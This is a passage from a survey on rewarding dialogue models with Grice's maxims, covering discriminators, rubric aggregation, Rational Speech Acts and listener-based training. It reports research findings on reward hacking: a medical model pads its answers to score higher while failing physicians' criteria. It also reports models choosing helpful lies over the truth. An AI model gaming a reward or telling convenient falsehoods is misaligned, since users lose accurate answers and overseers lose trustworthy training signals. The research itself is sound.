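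Li and colleagues wrote a reward with three terms. They did not cite Grice, but two of the terms resemble his maxims. The first term, ease of answering, penalises a turn $a$ if a dull reply is likely to follow it. They listed eight dull replies, the set $S$, and used a separately trained dialogue model to estimate how probable each one was:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p(s \mid a)$$

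Here $N_S$ is the number of dull replies and $N_s$ the number of words in each. The second term, informativity, compares a speaker's turn with the same speaker's previous turn. The model represents each turn as a list of numbers, $h$, and the reward falls as the two lists become more alike:

$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_{p_i}, h_{p_{i+1}})$$

The third term, coherence, asks how probable the turn is given the previous two turns, $p_i$ and $q_i$, and how well one could guess the last of them, $q_i$, from the new turn:

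$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a}\log p(a \mid q_i, p_i) + \frac{1}{N_{q_i}}\log p_{\text{backward}}(q_i \mid a)$$

The final reward was $0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$, where $r_3$ measured coherence. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey, explains that the first two terms alone favour conversations that change the subject too often for users to follow. In Gricean terms, a reward for new information needs to be balanced by a reward for relation.

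Li and colleagues first trained a model on about 80 million pairs of lines from film and television subtitles. They then trained it to produce replies that scored well on coherence alone, and used the resulting model as their main baseline. Finally, they simulated conversations of up to five turns between two copies of the model and used reinforcement learning to raise the total reward over the conversation.

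On 1,000 opening messages, the new model's simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average, compared with 3.40 for the baseline and 2.68 for the original model. This measure is biased towards the new model, because a conversation counted as over once it became dull or repetitive, and two of the reward terms penalised those faults. Human judgements are better evidence. Raters preferred the new model's five-turn conversations 72% of the time and the baseline's 12% of the time. They also found its single replies easier to answer, by 52% to 23%. But on the general quality of a single reply, they preferred the new model by only 40% to 36%.

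The model also learned habits that the reward did not penalize. It often ended a turn by asking the user a question. When asked for its full name, it replied, "What's yours?", which is easy to answer but tells the user nothing. Because $r_2$ compared only a speaker's consecutive turns, some conversations repeated over longer cycles, with a speaker asking for a name, then an age, then the name again. Sometimes the model drifted to a less relevant topic, which Li and colleagues attributed to a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition. The reward also had no term for truth. Li and colleagues concluded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that matters in a conversation and that rewards from real people would be better.

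### Discriminators for the four maxims

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, used Grice explicitly. Their task was to continue a passage, given its first five sentences, and their language model tended to be repetitive, generic and self-contradictory. They built four discriminators, small models that tell good text from bad, and added their scores to the language model's own:

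$$f_\lambda(x, y) = \log P_{\text{lm}}(y \mid x) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, s_k(x, y)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the opening, $y$ is a candidate continuation, $s_k$ is the score from discriminator $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is its weight. The first term favours text to which the language model assigns high probability.

Each discriminator learned from a different contrast:

- The repetition discriminator, for quantity, measures how similar each word is to the words just before it. Holtzman and colleagues trained it to score human continuations above the language model's, which repeated themselves more.
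- The entailment discriminator covers quality and part of quantity. It learned from more than 940,000 sentence pairs labelled as contradiction, entailment (the second sentence follows from the first) or neutral. It compares each new sentence with all the earlier ones and keeps the score of the least neutral pair, so one contradiction is enough to lower the score.
- The relevance discriminator, for relation, learned to tell the true continuation of a passage from one taken at random from another passage.
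- The style discriminator, for manner, looks only at word choice. It learned to tell human vocabulary from the language model's narrower range.

The quality discriminator therefore checks only whether a text contradicts itself. A consistent falsehood passes.

The system also learned the weights. It started with equal weights, wrote a continuation $\mathcal{A}(x)$, and compared its score with that of the human continuation $y$. It then adjusted the weights to shrink the squared difference:

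$$L_{\text{mix}} = \sum_{(x,y)} \big(f_\lambda(x, y) - f_\lambda(x, \mathcal{A}(x))\big)^2$$

If the system's text outscores the human text, this adjustment raises the weight of discriminators that favour the human text and lowers the weight of those that favour the system's. The weights therefore depend on how machine text differed from human text at the time, and do not measure how much each maxim matters to readers.

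The combined score guided decoding, the process in which a system chooses its words, and was not used to train the language model by reinforcement learning. At each step, the system extended several partial continuations and used the score to decide which to keep. Because the language model stayed fixed, it could not learn to exploit a discriminator over many rounds of training, which is one danger of using a score as a reward. However, the search can still find bad text that scores highly.

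Holtzman and colleagues tested the system on unpublished novels and on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor. For each comparison, crowd workers judged 100 pairs of continuations, with three workers per pair. The full system beat the plain language model by 47% to 32% on the novels and by 47% to 34% on the reviews. The researchers then tried each discriminator alone on the reviews. The middle column below gives the change on the criterion they designed it for, on a scale from −2 to 2.

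| Discriminator | Change on its own criterion | Judged better than the language model | Judged worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | +0.63 | 50% | 27% |
| Entailment | +0.02 | 39% | 41% |
| Relevance | +0.10 | 36% | 42% |
| Style | +0.16 | 38% | 38% |
| All four | +0.23 repetition, −0.02 contradiction, +0.19 relevance, −0.03 clarity | 47% | 34% |

Each discriminator improved scores on its own criterion, although a gain of 0.02 is barely an improvement. Only the repetition discriminator improved overall quality, and it also improved scores for contradiction, relevance and clarity more than the discriminators built for those criteria. Perhaps repetitive text looks worse to readers in every respect. Adding the other three discriminators did not improve on repetition alone, though the gap between 50% and 47% is too small to show that they did harm. A combined score can therefore include all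 four maxims while most of the benefit comes from one.

When raters compared the system's continuations of novels with the originals, they preferred the system's by 53% to 29%. On hotel reviews, they preferred the human text by 57% to 25%. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that the system usually continued a story straightforwardly, while the human continuations were more surprising and referred back to earlier events in complex ways. They had trouble getting crowd workers to spend much time on each passage and link the result for novels to shallow reading. If they are right, hurried raters may mark down the text that takes the most effort to read, and a reward trained on their ratings would do the same.

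### Why a sum can reward the wrong things

Rubric rewards revived the approach with much stronger judges, and most of them still use a weighted sum. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to produce the reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the marks. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score, so nobody has to tune the weights, but developers can no longer see which maxim an answer failed.

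*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the clearest evidence against the plain sum. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, then measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics of the kind used in training, and appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

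The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Mentioning an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it. When the reward is a sum, each criterion adds a fixed number of points however hard it is to meet, so a model can make up for a missed diagnosis by adding easy advice, such as reminders to drink water.

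They then kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how the verdicts were combined. They sorted the criteria into a few groups and counted a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, which raised appropriateness to 34.9. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, each worth 0.1 when the scores are summed. If three of them form a group, meeting one is worth 0.3 times the chance that the answer also meets the other two. That is 0.003 if each of the others has a 10% chance of being met, and 0.24 if each has a 90% chance. The model therefore gains much more from completing a group than from meeting easy criteria scattered across groups.

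| Reward (medical training) | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| The same, merged into one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

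A failure clause specifies something that voids a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. Neither changing the weights nor shortening the answers helped, so giving brevity more weight may not fix a Gricean reward. The single group in the last row is close to the minimum rule, because it gives credit only if every condition is met. It did well on appropriateness, but in about two thirds of the batches every sampled answer earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those batches.

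Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar reversal to what the rubrics left out. Both explanations seem partly right. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which gaps in the rubric cannot explain. But every trained version still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness, and adding material still raised the reward because it summed the group scores.

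Appropriateness fell less in ordinary dialogue (7.1 points) than in medicine (28.9 points) on the same kind of test, and it rose by 16.0 points in creative writing. Two judges without a rubric also preferred the trained dialogue model to the untrained one. Medical advice may be an unusually bad case, since one missed decision can outweigh everything else in the answer.

Maxim scores could be grouped in a similar way. A developer could reward a piece of information only if it is true and relevant, so that quantity alone adds nothing to the reward. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, which adjusts the criteria's scores using a graph of how they depend on one another.

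Several recent systems use gates. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer gets zero if it scores below 0.5 on one essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. It also gets zero for repetition loops or mixed languages. *V-Rubrics* (2026), on training models to describe images faithfully, lists pitfalls, and an answer that falls into one loses the credit it earned on everything else. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, uses a narrower gate, in which breaking a strict criterion penalizes only the part of the score that criterion belongs to. For the maxims, this narrower gate would suit manner, and a gate on the whole reward would suit quality, at least for questions where a false answer is dangerous.

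### Weights that do not mean what they say

Equal weights do not give the maxims equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may score good and bad answers far apart on one criterion and close together on another, and the first criterion then dominates the sum. In the museum example, the two answers differ by 0.35 on manner and by only 0.05 on apparent quality, so manner has seven times the effect on the gap between their total scores.

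The same thing could happen with real judges. Pawar and colleagues found that the models they audited mostly passed the judge's test for quality but tended to be verbose. If nearly every answer passes on quality, training will respond mostly to the other three maxims, whatever weight quality has. A developer can check for this before training by sampling several answers per prompt and measuring how much each score varies. Rescaling the scores to vary equally could amplify the judge's mistakes, which may account for most of the variation on a criterion that almost every answer passes.

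Designers can set the weights, a model can learn them from people's preferences, or training can adapt them as it goes. *RUBAS* tried different settings and then fixed the best, with separate weights for different types of task. A Gricean reward could also vary its weights by task, since brevity matters more in an answer about opening hours than in an explanation of a diagnosis. Some criteria overlap, as quantity and manner do on wordiness. For such cases, *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes weights that account for the correlation between the criteria's scores, so that the same fault isn't counted twice.

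### Bad rubrics and careless judges

No rule for combining scores can correct for criteria that favor the worse answer. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured how much a poor rubric can mislead a reward model. They had two small language models write rubrics for 300 hard pairs of answers in which the worse answer had the more attractive style. GPT-5 then rated each rubric on how well it captured the prompt's intent and separated the better answer from the worse.

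| Reward model | No rubric | Poor rubric | Good rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu 3 | 50.3% | 39.6% | 58.5% |
| Built on Qwen3 | 61.0% | 49.3% | 74.7% |

The figures are the share of pairs in which the reward model picked the better answer, so random guessing would score 50%. Part of the gap arises because GPT-5 sorted the rubrics by whether they favoured the right answer. But the reward models did worse with a poor rubric than with none, so they were following it even when it led to the wrong answer.

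Kawabata and Sugawara took their remedy from theories of cooperative communication, including Grice's, in which speakers learn what helps their listeners and listeners learn whom to trust. They applied these theories to the rubric writer and the reward model rather than to the answers. For each pair of answers, they generated 16 rubrics and kept two: the one that shifted the model most towards the right choice and the one that shifted it most towards the wrong choice. They then trained one model to write helpful rubrics and another to classify a rubric as helpful or misleading before judging the answers. If the second model classifies a rubric as misleading, the system ignores it and judges without one.

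The system was much less affected by poor rubrics. When nine rubrics in ten were poor, the Qwen3 version was right about 70% of the time, compared with 52% for a reward model that followed every rubric. When nine in ten were good, the weaker Tulu version did slightly worse than that reward model, probably because it rejected some useful rubrics. Language models trained on the new system's choices also won more comparisons than models trained on an ordinary reward model's choices, with gains of 6 percentage points for Tulu and 2.7 for Qwen3 after correcting for length.

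If the matched-pair test shows that a judge does better without one of the written criteria, the developer should drop it.

Groups and gates also depend on the judge checking every part of a requirement, which judges often fail to do. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a judge had wrongly given credit during training. The most common error, at 32.9%, was passing an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the mix of error types was similar. A judge can easily make this mistake with a criterion such as "true, relevant and supported by evidence", so it is safer to have the judge mark each part separately and to use a formula that gives credit only when every part is met.

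When a gate on quality fails, the failure is harder to notice if the judge has nothing to check an answer against. *PReMISE* (2026) gives the example of a shop whose policy allows 30 days to return electronics. A chatbot invents a 60-day window, and a judge using a rubric for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give it a high score. That score would let the invented answer through the gate. Giving the judge the shop's policy would help more than any change to the weights.

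### Training directly on the maxims

Very little work trains a dialogue model on scores for Grice's maxims, and apparently none uses all four as a reinforcement learning reward. The survey *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022) suggests one reason: earlier attempts to build the maxims directly into programs had difficulty because the maxims are vague and overlap so much.

The nearest experiment is in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, whose reward included a measure of completeness much like Grice's first maxim of quantity. The researchers dropped two criteria on which the judge agreed poorly with people and added together the scores for the other two. One measured how close a reply's meaning was to what a person had said next, and the other, completeness, measured whether the reply included all the same information. Each score ranged from 0 to 1, so the highest possible reward was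 2.

During training, the reward rose to about 1.4, or about 1.8 when the model reasoned before replying. But the model became worse at predicting the real human replies, and the average log-probability it gave them fell from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and to −10.2 with it. In blind comparisons on 100 samples, raters never preferred the trained model's replies to the human ones, whereas they preferred the untrained model's replies 36.5% of the time. The trained model had become verbose and over-accommodating, adding needless affirmations and stray details.

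Both criteria reward a response for including things and neither penalises excess, so the result fits what happened with the medical rubrics. It is weak evidence about a full Gricean reward, because the model and its judge had only three billion parameters each and the task was to predict what a person would say in everyday conversation, not to answer a user's question. Testing whether the missing criteria prevent the padding would require an experiment with all four maxims, a strong judge and a separate check on truth.

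## Rewarding what the listener learns or decides

A developer who scores the maxims one at a time must decide what each one requires, how to separate overlapping faults, and how much weight to give each maxim. Alternatively, the developer can leave the maxims out of the reward and score an answer higher when its reader ends up better informed or makes a better choice. Grice hoped to show that following the maxims is reasonable, given what people want from conversation. If he was right, a model trained to produce these outcomes should end up following the maxims anyway.

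### Speakers who reason about listeners

The best-known mathematical version of this idea is the Rational Speech Acts framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. It starts with a literal listener, who hears an utterance $u$, rules out every state of the world $s$ in which $u$ is false, and otherwise keeps to prior beliefs $P(s)$:

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto t(u,s)\,P(s)$$

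Here $t(u,s)$ is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The speaker knows the true state and favours utterances that lead the literal listener to believe in it, minus a cost $C(u)$ for the effort of speaking:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big\{\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big\}$$

The larger $\alpha$ is, the more reliably the speaker picks the best utterance. Finally, a pragmatic listener infers which state would have led such a speaker to say $u$.

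Suppose that either all the apples in a basket are red or only some are, with equal probability. The speaker can say "some are red" or "all are red". "Some" is literally true in both cases, so it leaves the literal listener at 50–50, while "all" tells the listener that every apple is red. With $\alpha = 1$ and no penalty for either utterance, a speaker who sees that all the apples are red will say "all" two-thirds of the time. A speaker who sees that only some are red must say "some". A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore puts the chance that not all are red at 75%, which is an implicature derived without an explicit maxim.

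Several maxims follow from the same formula. The speaker never chooses a false utterance, because it gives the true state a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Preferring "all" to "some" is the first maxim of quantity. The cost term produces the second maxim of quantity and the demand for brevity. Without it, the speaker would have no reason to prefer "all are red" to "every last one of the apples is red", which conveys no more and takes longer to say.

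*Pragmatics in Language Grounding* notes that the framework assumes the speaker chooses from a fixed, known list of utterances, and that most applications cover a single turn. A language model can write almost anything, so a developer can use the framework's idea more easily than its calculation.

The result also depends on what the speaker wants. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes a version of the model that adds a social utility, which is higher when the utterance makes the listener believe something pleasant and so gives the speaker an incentive to tell white lies.

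### Agents that share a reward

In *Emergence of Gricean Maxims from Multi-Agent Decision Theory* (2013), Vogel, Bodoia and colleagues tested whether maxim-like behaviour would appear in a task lasting many turns. Two software agents searched a maze of 231 squares for the ace of spades. Each could see the card only when standing on it, and neither knew where the other was. The agents received a large reward when both reached the card and a small penalty for every other action, including speaking.

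One kind of agent, ListenerBot, could understand messages but not send them. The other, DialogBot, kept an estimate of its partner's beliefs and could send any of five messages, such as "top" or "left". To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers had DialogBot treat its partner as a ListenerBot, which does not reason about anyone else's beliefs. They ran each pairing from 500 starting positions and counted a game as a success if both agents reached the card within 50 moves.

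Two ListenerBots succeeded in 84.4% of games, a mixed pair in 87.2% and two DialogBots in 90.6%. The average number of moves fell from 19.8 to 16.6. Since ListenerBots cannot speak, this comparison can't separate the benefit of a partner that talks from the benefit of one that reasons about beliefs.

The planning program improved the agents' strategies step by step, and some early strategies involved lying about the card's location or not reporting it. Lies confused the partner and lowered the shared reward, so truthful reports replaced them. When DialogBot found the card in the lower left corner, it alternated between "left" and "bottom" to get round the limits of its vocabulary. Vogel and colleagues conclude that quality, relation and the first maxim of quantity emerged. They expected the second maxim of quantity and manner to emerge too, but the agents had only five fixed messages and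 so could not ramble or be obscure. A companion paper, *Implicatures and Nested Beliefs in Approximate Decentralized-POMDPs* (Vogel, Potts and Jurafsky, 2013), reports that agents of this kind also arrive at implicatures as a by-product of pursuing a joint reward.

Written maxims can still be useful when speaker and listener share a goal. In *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) put the maxims into the prompt of a GPT-4 agent that helped a person collect gems on a grid. The agent used them to diagnose unclear instructions. For example, it treated a request for a nonexistent key as a breach of quality. Across 55 instructions, it was more accurate than a version without the norms. But the agent with the norms also had to reason about which norm an instruction broke before it responded, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning.

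### Putting honesty and helpfulness on one scale

In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which a lie can help the listener, unlike in the maze. They treated honesty as Grice's maxim of quality and scored a true utterance +1 and a false one −1. They treated helpfulness as the maxim of relation, on the theory that a remark is relevant if it improves the listener's next decision.

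In their task, a language model plays a guide in a forest where tourists pick mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its pattern. Tourists know none of these values and choose one mushroom from each patch of three. The guide may send one message of the form "Red is worth +2", naming one of six features and one of five values, so there are 30 possible messages.

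The helpfulness of a message $u$ is the payoff that the tourist can expect after hearing it:

$$U_{\text{help}}(u) = \sum_a \pi_L(a \mid u)\, R(a)$$

Here $R(a)$ is the true value of mushroom $a$, and $\pi_L(a \mid u)$ is the probability that the tourist picks it. The tourist takes the message as true and is more likely to pick the mushrooms that now look best. The parameter $\beta_L$ sets the strength of this preference.

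In one patch from the prompts, red is worth +2, green 0 and blue −2, while striped is worth +1, spotted 0 and solid −1. The patch has a striped red mushroom (+3), a solid blue one (−3) and a solid green one (−1). If the tourist assumes that unmentioned features add nothing, and $\beta_L$ is 1, the payoffs are as follows.

| Message | True? | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| "Green is worth 0" | Yes | −0.33 |
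| "Striped is worth +1" | Yes | 0.88 |
| "Red is worth +2" | Yes | 1.93 |
| "Striped is worth +2" | No | 1.93 |

The first message is true but useless, because the tourist still picks at random. The exaggeration in the last row helps the tourist, but no more than the best true message does, so the guide has no reason to lie here.

To describe how a speaker trades the two values off, Liu and colleagues combined them in a weighted sum:

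$$U = \lambda\, U_{\text{help}} + (1-\lambda)\, U_{\text{honest}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0, where only truth matters, to 1, where only the payoff matters. In an invented example, the best true hint is worth 1.3 to the listener and a false one 1.6. The true hint scores $1.3\lambda + (1-\lambda)$ and the false one $1.6\lambda - (1-\lambda)$. The false hint scores higher only if $0.3\lambda$ exceeds $2(1-\lambda)$, which means $\lambda$ must be above about 0.87.

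That margin for honesty depends on the stakes. A lie scores higher than the truth when it improves the listener's payoff by more than $2(1-\lambda)/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, that threshold is 2. A developer who used this sum as a reward would reward lies whenever the stakes were high enough, and counting the payoff in pence instead of pounds would make lying more attractive. The truthfulness gate avoids this because no payoff can make up for a false statement.

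### What the models did

Liu and colleagues used the formula to measure existing models and did not train any with it. They tested seven models, collecting 30 responses in each situation. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The researchers then found the $\lambda$ that best fitted each model's choices. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for direct answers and the second is for answers after reasoning.

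| Model | Truthful messages | Helpful messages | Fitted $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98% → 96% | 66% → 73% | 0.15 → 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 100% → 100% | 90% → 91% | 0.35 → 0.32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% → 100% | 89% → 90% | 0.32 → 0.35 |
| Llama 2 | 41% → 56% | 51% → 87% | 0.56 → 0.80 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 59% → 57% | 74% → 94% | 0.68 → 0.90 |
| Mixtral | 63% → 55% | 61% → 60% | 0.55 → 0.65 |
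| Mixtral Instruct | 91% → 57% | 72% → 83% | 0.50 → 0.85 |

The Llama and Mixtral pairs each compare a model before and after what the researchers call RLHF. When the models answered directly, truthfulness and helpfulness rose in both pairs. But the later versions had also learned from example answers, so preference feedback may not explain all of the increase.

Six of the seven models were more helpful when they reasoned before answering, though the two GPT-4 models barely changed. Truthfulness fell in four models, but by only two percentage points in two of them. It fell sharply in Mixtral Instruct, from 91% of messages to 57%, and 81% of the false messages were helpful. The comparison is a little uneven because only 62.5% of Mixtral Instruct's direct answers followed the required format, compared with 94.1% of its answers after reasoning. Liu and colleagues noticed that the Llama and Mixtral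 models' written reasoning focused on steering the tourist, which may have led them to neglect whether their messages were true. The GPT-4 models' results show that the task did not force a choice between truthfulness and helpfulness.

A second experiment did put truth and helpfulness in conflict. The guide could only say a given message or stay silent, and many of the messages were either false but helpful or true but misleading. For instance, in one patch "Spotted is worth +1" was false but pointed to the best mushroom. The original Mixtral had a fitted $\lambda$ of 1.00, meaning that truth had no effect on its choices, while Mixtral Instruct, answering directly, had 0.08. When GPT-4 Turbo reasoned first, 94% of the messages it agreed to say were true. That fell to 44% when the prompt told it to make sure that tourists chose tasty mushrooms and allowed it to lie. It behaved similarly when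 the researchers changed the task to giving advice on houses or restaurant dishes.

People given neutral instructions behaved like the GPT-4 Turbo that was allowed to lie. They were more willing to say something false when it would help more. People also round the time when a stranger asks for it, and this usually bothers no one. Fitting $\lambda$ to human behaviour would therefore produce an assistant that tells convenient falsehoods about as often as people do, which few developers would want in answers about medicine.

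All seven models are long out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the mushroom task on current ones. Later work on related conflicts suggests the opposite about reasoning. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models from several families realistic moral dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, and found that reasoning consistently made them more honest. The content of the reasoning often predicted the final choice poorly, so the arguments in it may not be what made the models more honest.

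Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a Rational Speech Acts model of politeness. They asked language models what someone would say about, for example, a friend's cake that deserved one star. Versions that reasoned, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini, gave more weight to informing the friend and less to sparing the friend's feelings. Newer models have also replaced these. Neither study repeats Liu and colleagues' conflict, in which the lie benefits the listener materially, but together they give reason not to assume that reasoning makes models less honest.

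Murthy and colleagues also tracked eight training runs on small open models, using two starting models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The weights on informing and pleasing shifted most in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model appeared to matter more for the final balance than the feedback or the method. If that holds for larger models, the same listener-based reward will produce models that balance informing and pleasing differently, depending on the starting model.

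### Training with a simulated listener

Two projects from 2024 used the listener as a source of training signal. Both dealt with confidence, where the literal truth of a statement poorly predicts what a reader will conclude from it.

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had a language model answer 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. A second model played a listener who did not know the answer and had to accept or reject each response. This model tended to use its own knowledge, so the researchers blanked out the answers to make the listener judge by how sure the speaker sounded. They ranked the possible outcomes as follows.

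1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. These rank equally.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

They then trained the speaker directly on pairs of its own responses in which this ranking placed one above the other. This training rewarded confident-sounding responses only when they were right.

A test with human listeners is the best evidence that the method works, since the automatic tests used the same listener model as the training. Five people judged 79 answers from the original model and 78 from the trained one, all to questions they could not answer themselves. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one. The number of right answers they accepted hardly changed, from 31 to 30.

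Modelling the listener also improved truthfulness more than rewarding correct answers alone. On a separate test of common misconceptions, 27% of the original model's answers were truthful, compared with 39% for a version trained on correctness alone and 55% for the listener-trained version. The last gain came partly from saying less, as the informativeness score fell from 99% to 90%.

The trained speaker also picked up habits that no one would write into a rubric. It added more detail to its answers, because detail makes a speaker sound knowledgeable. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered correctly, gave its confidence as 100% and added "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that users might find this off-putting. The listener decided only whether to accept the answer, so training did not penalize rudeness or padding.

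Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, extended the approach to whole paragraphs. They aimed for calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the speaker is right. They defined it by the reader's beliefs, so a model is calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts. They trained a small Llama model for this purpose.

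1. Take a trivia question with a known answer and turn it into an open request, such as a paragraph on the topic.
2. Have the model write the paragraph without seeing the question.
3. Have a simulated reader use the paragraph to forecast the answer to the original question.
4. Reward the model with $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer, a scoring rule that favours honest odds.

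Before this stage, the researchers taught the model to express doubt. They sampled many paragraphs on the same topic, had another model summarise them with a confidence level for each claim based on how often it appeared, and trained the first model on the summaries. During reinforcement learning, they penalised the model for drifting from its starting version, to limit over-optimisation against the simulated reader.

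The trained model was much better calibrated than one trained for factual accuracy, and at least as accurate, with both human and simulated readers. The improvement carried over to science questions and short biographies, which the model had not been trained on. In the biographies, a version trained only on the summaries was more accurate, claim by claim, than the model trained for factual accuracy. Band and colleagues attribute this to a larger share of imprecise claims, which are easier to get right but help the reader less.

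### Which breaches damage joint work

These experiments do not show how much each maxim matters to a listener who has to act. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy examined this in *Flout at Your Own Risk* (July 2026), using a block-building task. Three "directors" each see one side of a target structure and give instructions to a "builder", who alone can move the blocks. Language models play all the parts. Unlike Grice, the paper calls any breach of a maxim a flout, even an accidental one.

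The researchers first argue mathematically that an instruction is fully usable only if it follows all the maxims. A false or irrelevant instruction matches no correct move, so it should lead to failed moves. A padded, incomplete or ambiguous instruction does match a correct move, but that move is harder to recover, so the builder may make a legal move that is wrong. Much of this follows from how they define the maxims. Their formula also gives full marks to an instruction padded with true facts already visible on the board, because the formula doesn't penalize saying more.

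The results mostly fitted the predictions.

| Breach | How the researchers identified it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Wrong colour, size or layer in the instruction | Accurate instructions led to more successful moves ($p < 0.001$) |
| Relation | Instructions about a wall that was already complete | More failed moves, with both builders ($p \approx 0.007$ and $0.031$) |
| Quantity | Long instructions | Worse results with GPT-4.1-mini as builder ($p \approx 0.007$), no clear effect with GPT-5.4-mini |
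| Manner | Two instructions in one turn | Almost no effect |

VanderHoeven and colleagues rank the harm in that order, from quality down to manner. The ranking relies on statistical significance, which depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the effect. The tests are also not equally severe, since giving two instructions at once is a mild form of obscurity. Still, the order matches Grice's view that lying is worse than rambling, and it comes from a count of failed moves rather than opinions of the answers.

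In the quantity result, the stronger builder coped with long-winded instructions, so a reward based on its success would hardly penalise them. A human reader in a hurry may struggle with them, as the weaker builder did. If developers use the best available model as the simulated listener, training will do little to discourage padding and unclear wording.

The researchers also trained small open models as directors on 6,201 pairs in which the preferred instruction was the one the builder had acted on. The trained directors described the blocks more accurately and caused fewer failed moves. The builder chose among instructions with a tool that estimated how far each would advance the structure, so its choices reflected progress on the task as well as persuasive wording. Joint work was still difficult. A single model with all the information and a list of valid moves finished with more than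 92% of the structure in place. With private views, a GPT-4.1-mini builder working from untrained directors' instructions typically added 6 to 8 percentage points in 20 turns, even with the tool.

### What a listener-based reward requires

Every success described above depended on knowing what the listener had to decide. The tasks involved mushrooms with known values, a maze with a card in it and trivia questions with known answers. Band and colleagues considered rewarding readers' real decisions but judged it too difficult, because someone would have to follow each reader until they made a choice based on what they had learned, and then see how it turned out. A person who asks an assistant how mortgages work may be buying a house, revising for an exam or just curious, and the most useful answer differs in each case.

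Measuring a single decision also makes lies look better than they are. The tourist who hears the false claim that spots are worth +1 picks the best mushroom in that patch, but still believes the claim at the next one. If the next patch has a spotted blue mushroom worth −2 and two solid green ones worth −1, the belief leads to the worst choice. A reward based on the tourist's choices across many patches would penalize the lie for this later harm, but the longer the period, the harder it is to tell which answer caused which result.

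The listener model needs as much testing as a judge does. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* warns that simulated listeners give only a rough indication of how people will interpret a system's words. It recommends evaluating with a model unlike the one being tested, and with people where possible. For training, a developer could use several simulated listeners, including a weak one that reads literally, and reduce the reward slightly for each word.

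The hardest condition to meet is that the speaker must not be able to manipulate the listener. In LACIE, the listener accepted answers that sounded sure, so rewarding acceptance alone would have taught the speaker to sound sure about everything. The researchers prevented this by checking the listener's beliefs against a list of correct answers. Most conversations have no such list, and a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's gains most from its absence. Where the developer can't check the outcome independently, the listener's satisfaction is another imperfect measure, and training will raise it whether or not the listener has learned anything true.

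## Quantity: padded answers and answers cut too short

Chatbots of the 2010s often gave too little information, with replies such as "I don't know". Models trained on people's preferences more often give too much, and attempts to shorten their answers can make them say too little.

### The "I don't know" problem

Li and colleagues used a reward to try to stop chatbots from overusing "I don't know", but the reward did not measure how strongly a chatbot favoured the phrase. Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020) set out to measure this in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*. They count "I don't know" as a breach of quantity when the chatbot could have given a more informative answer.

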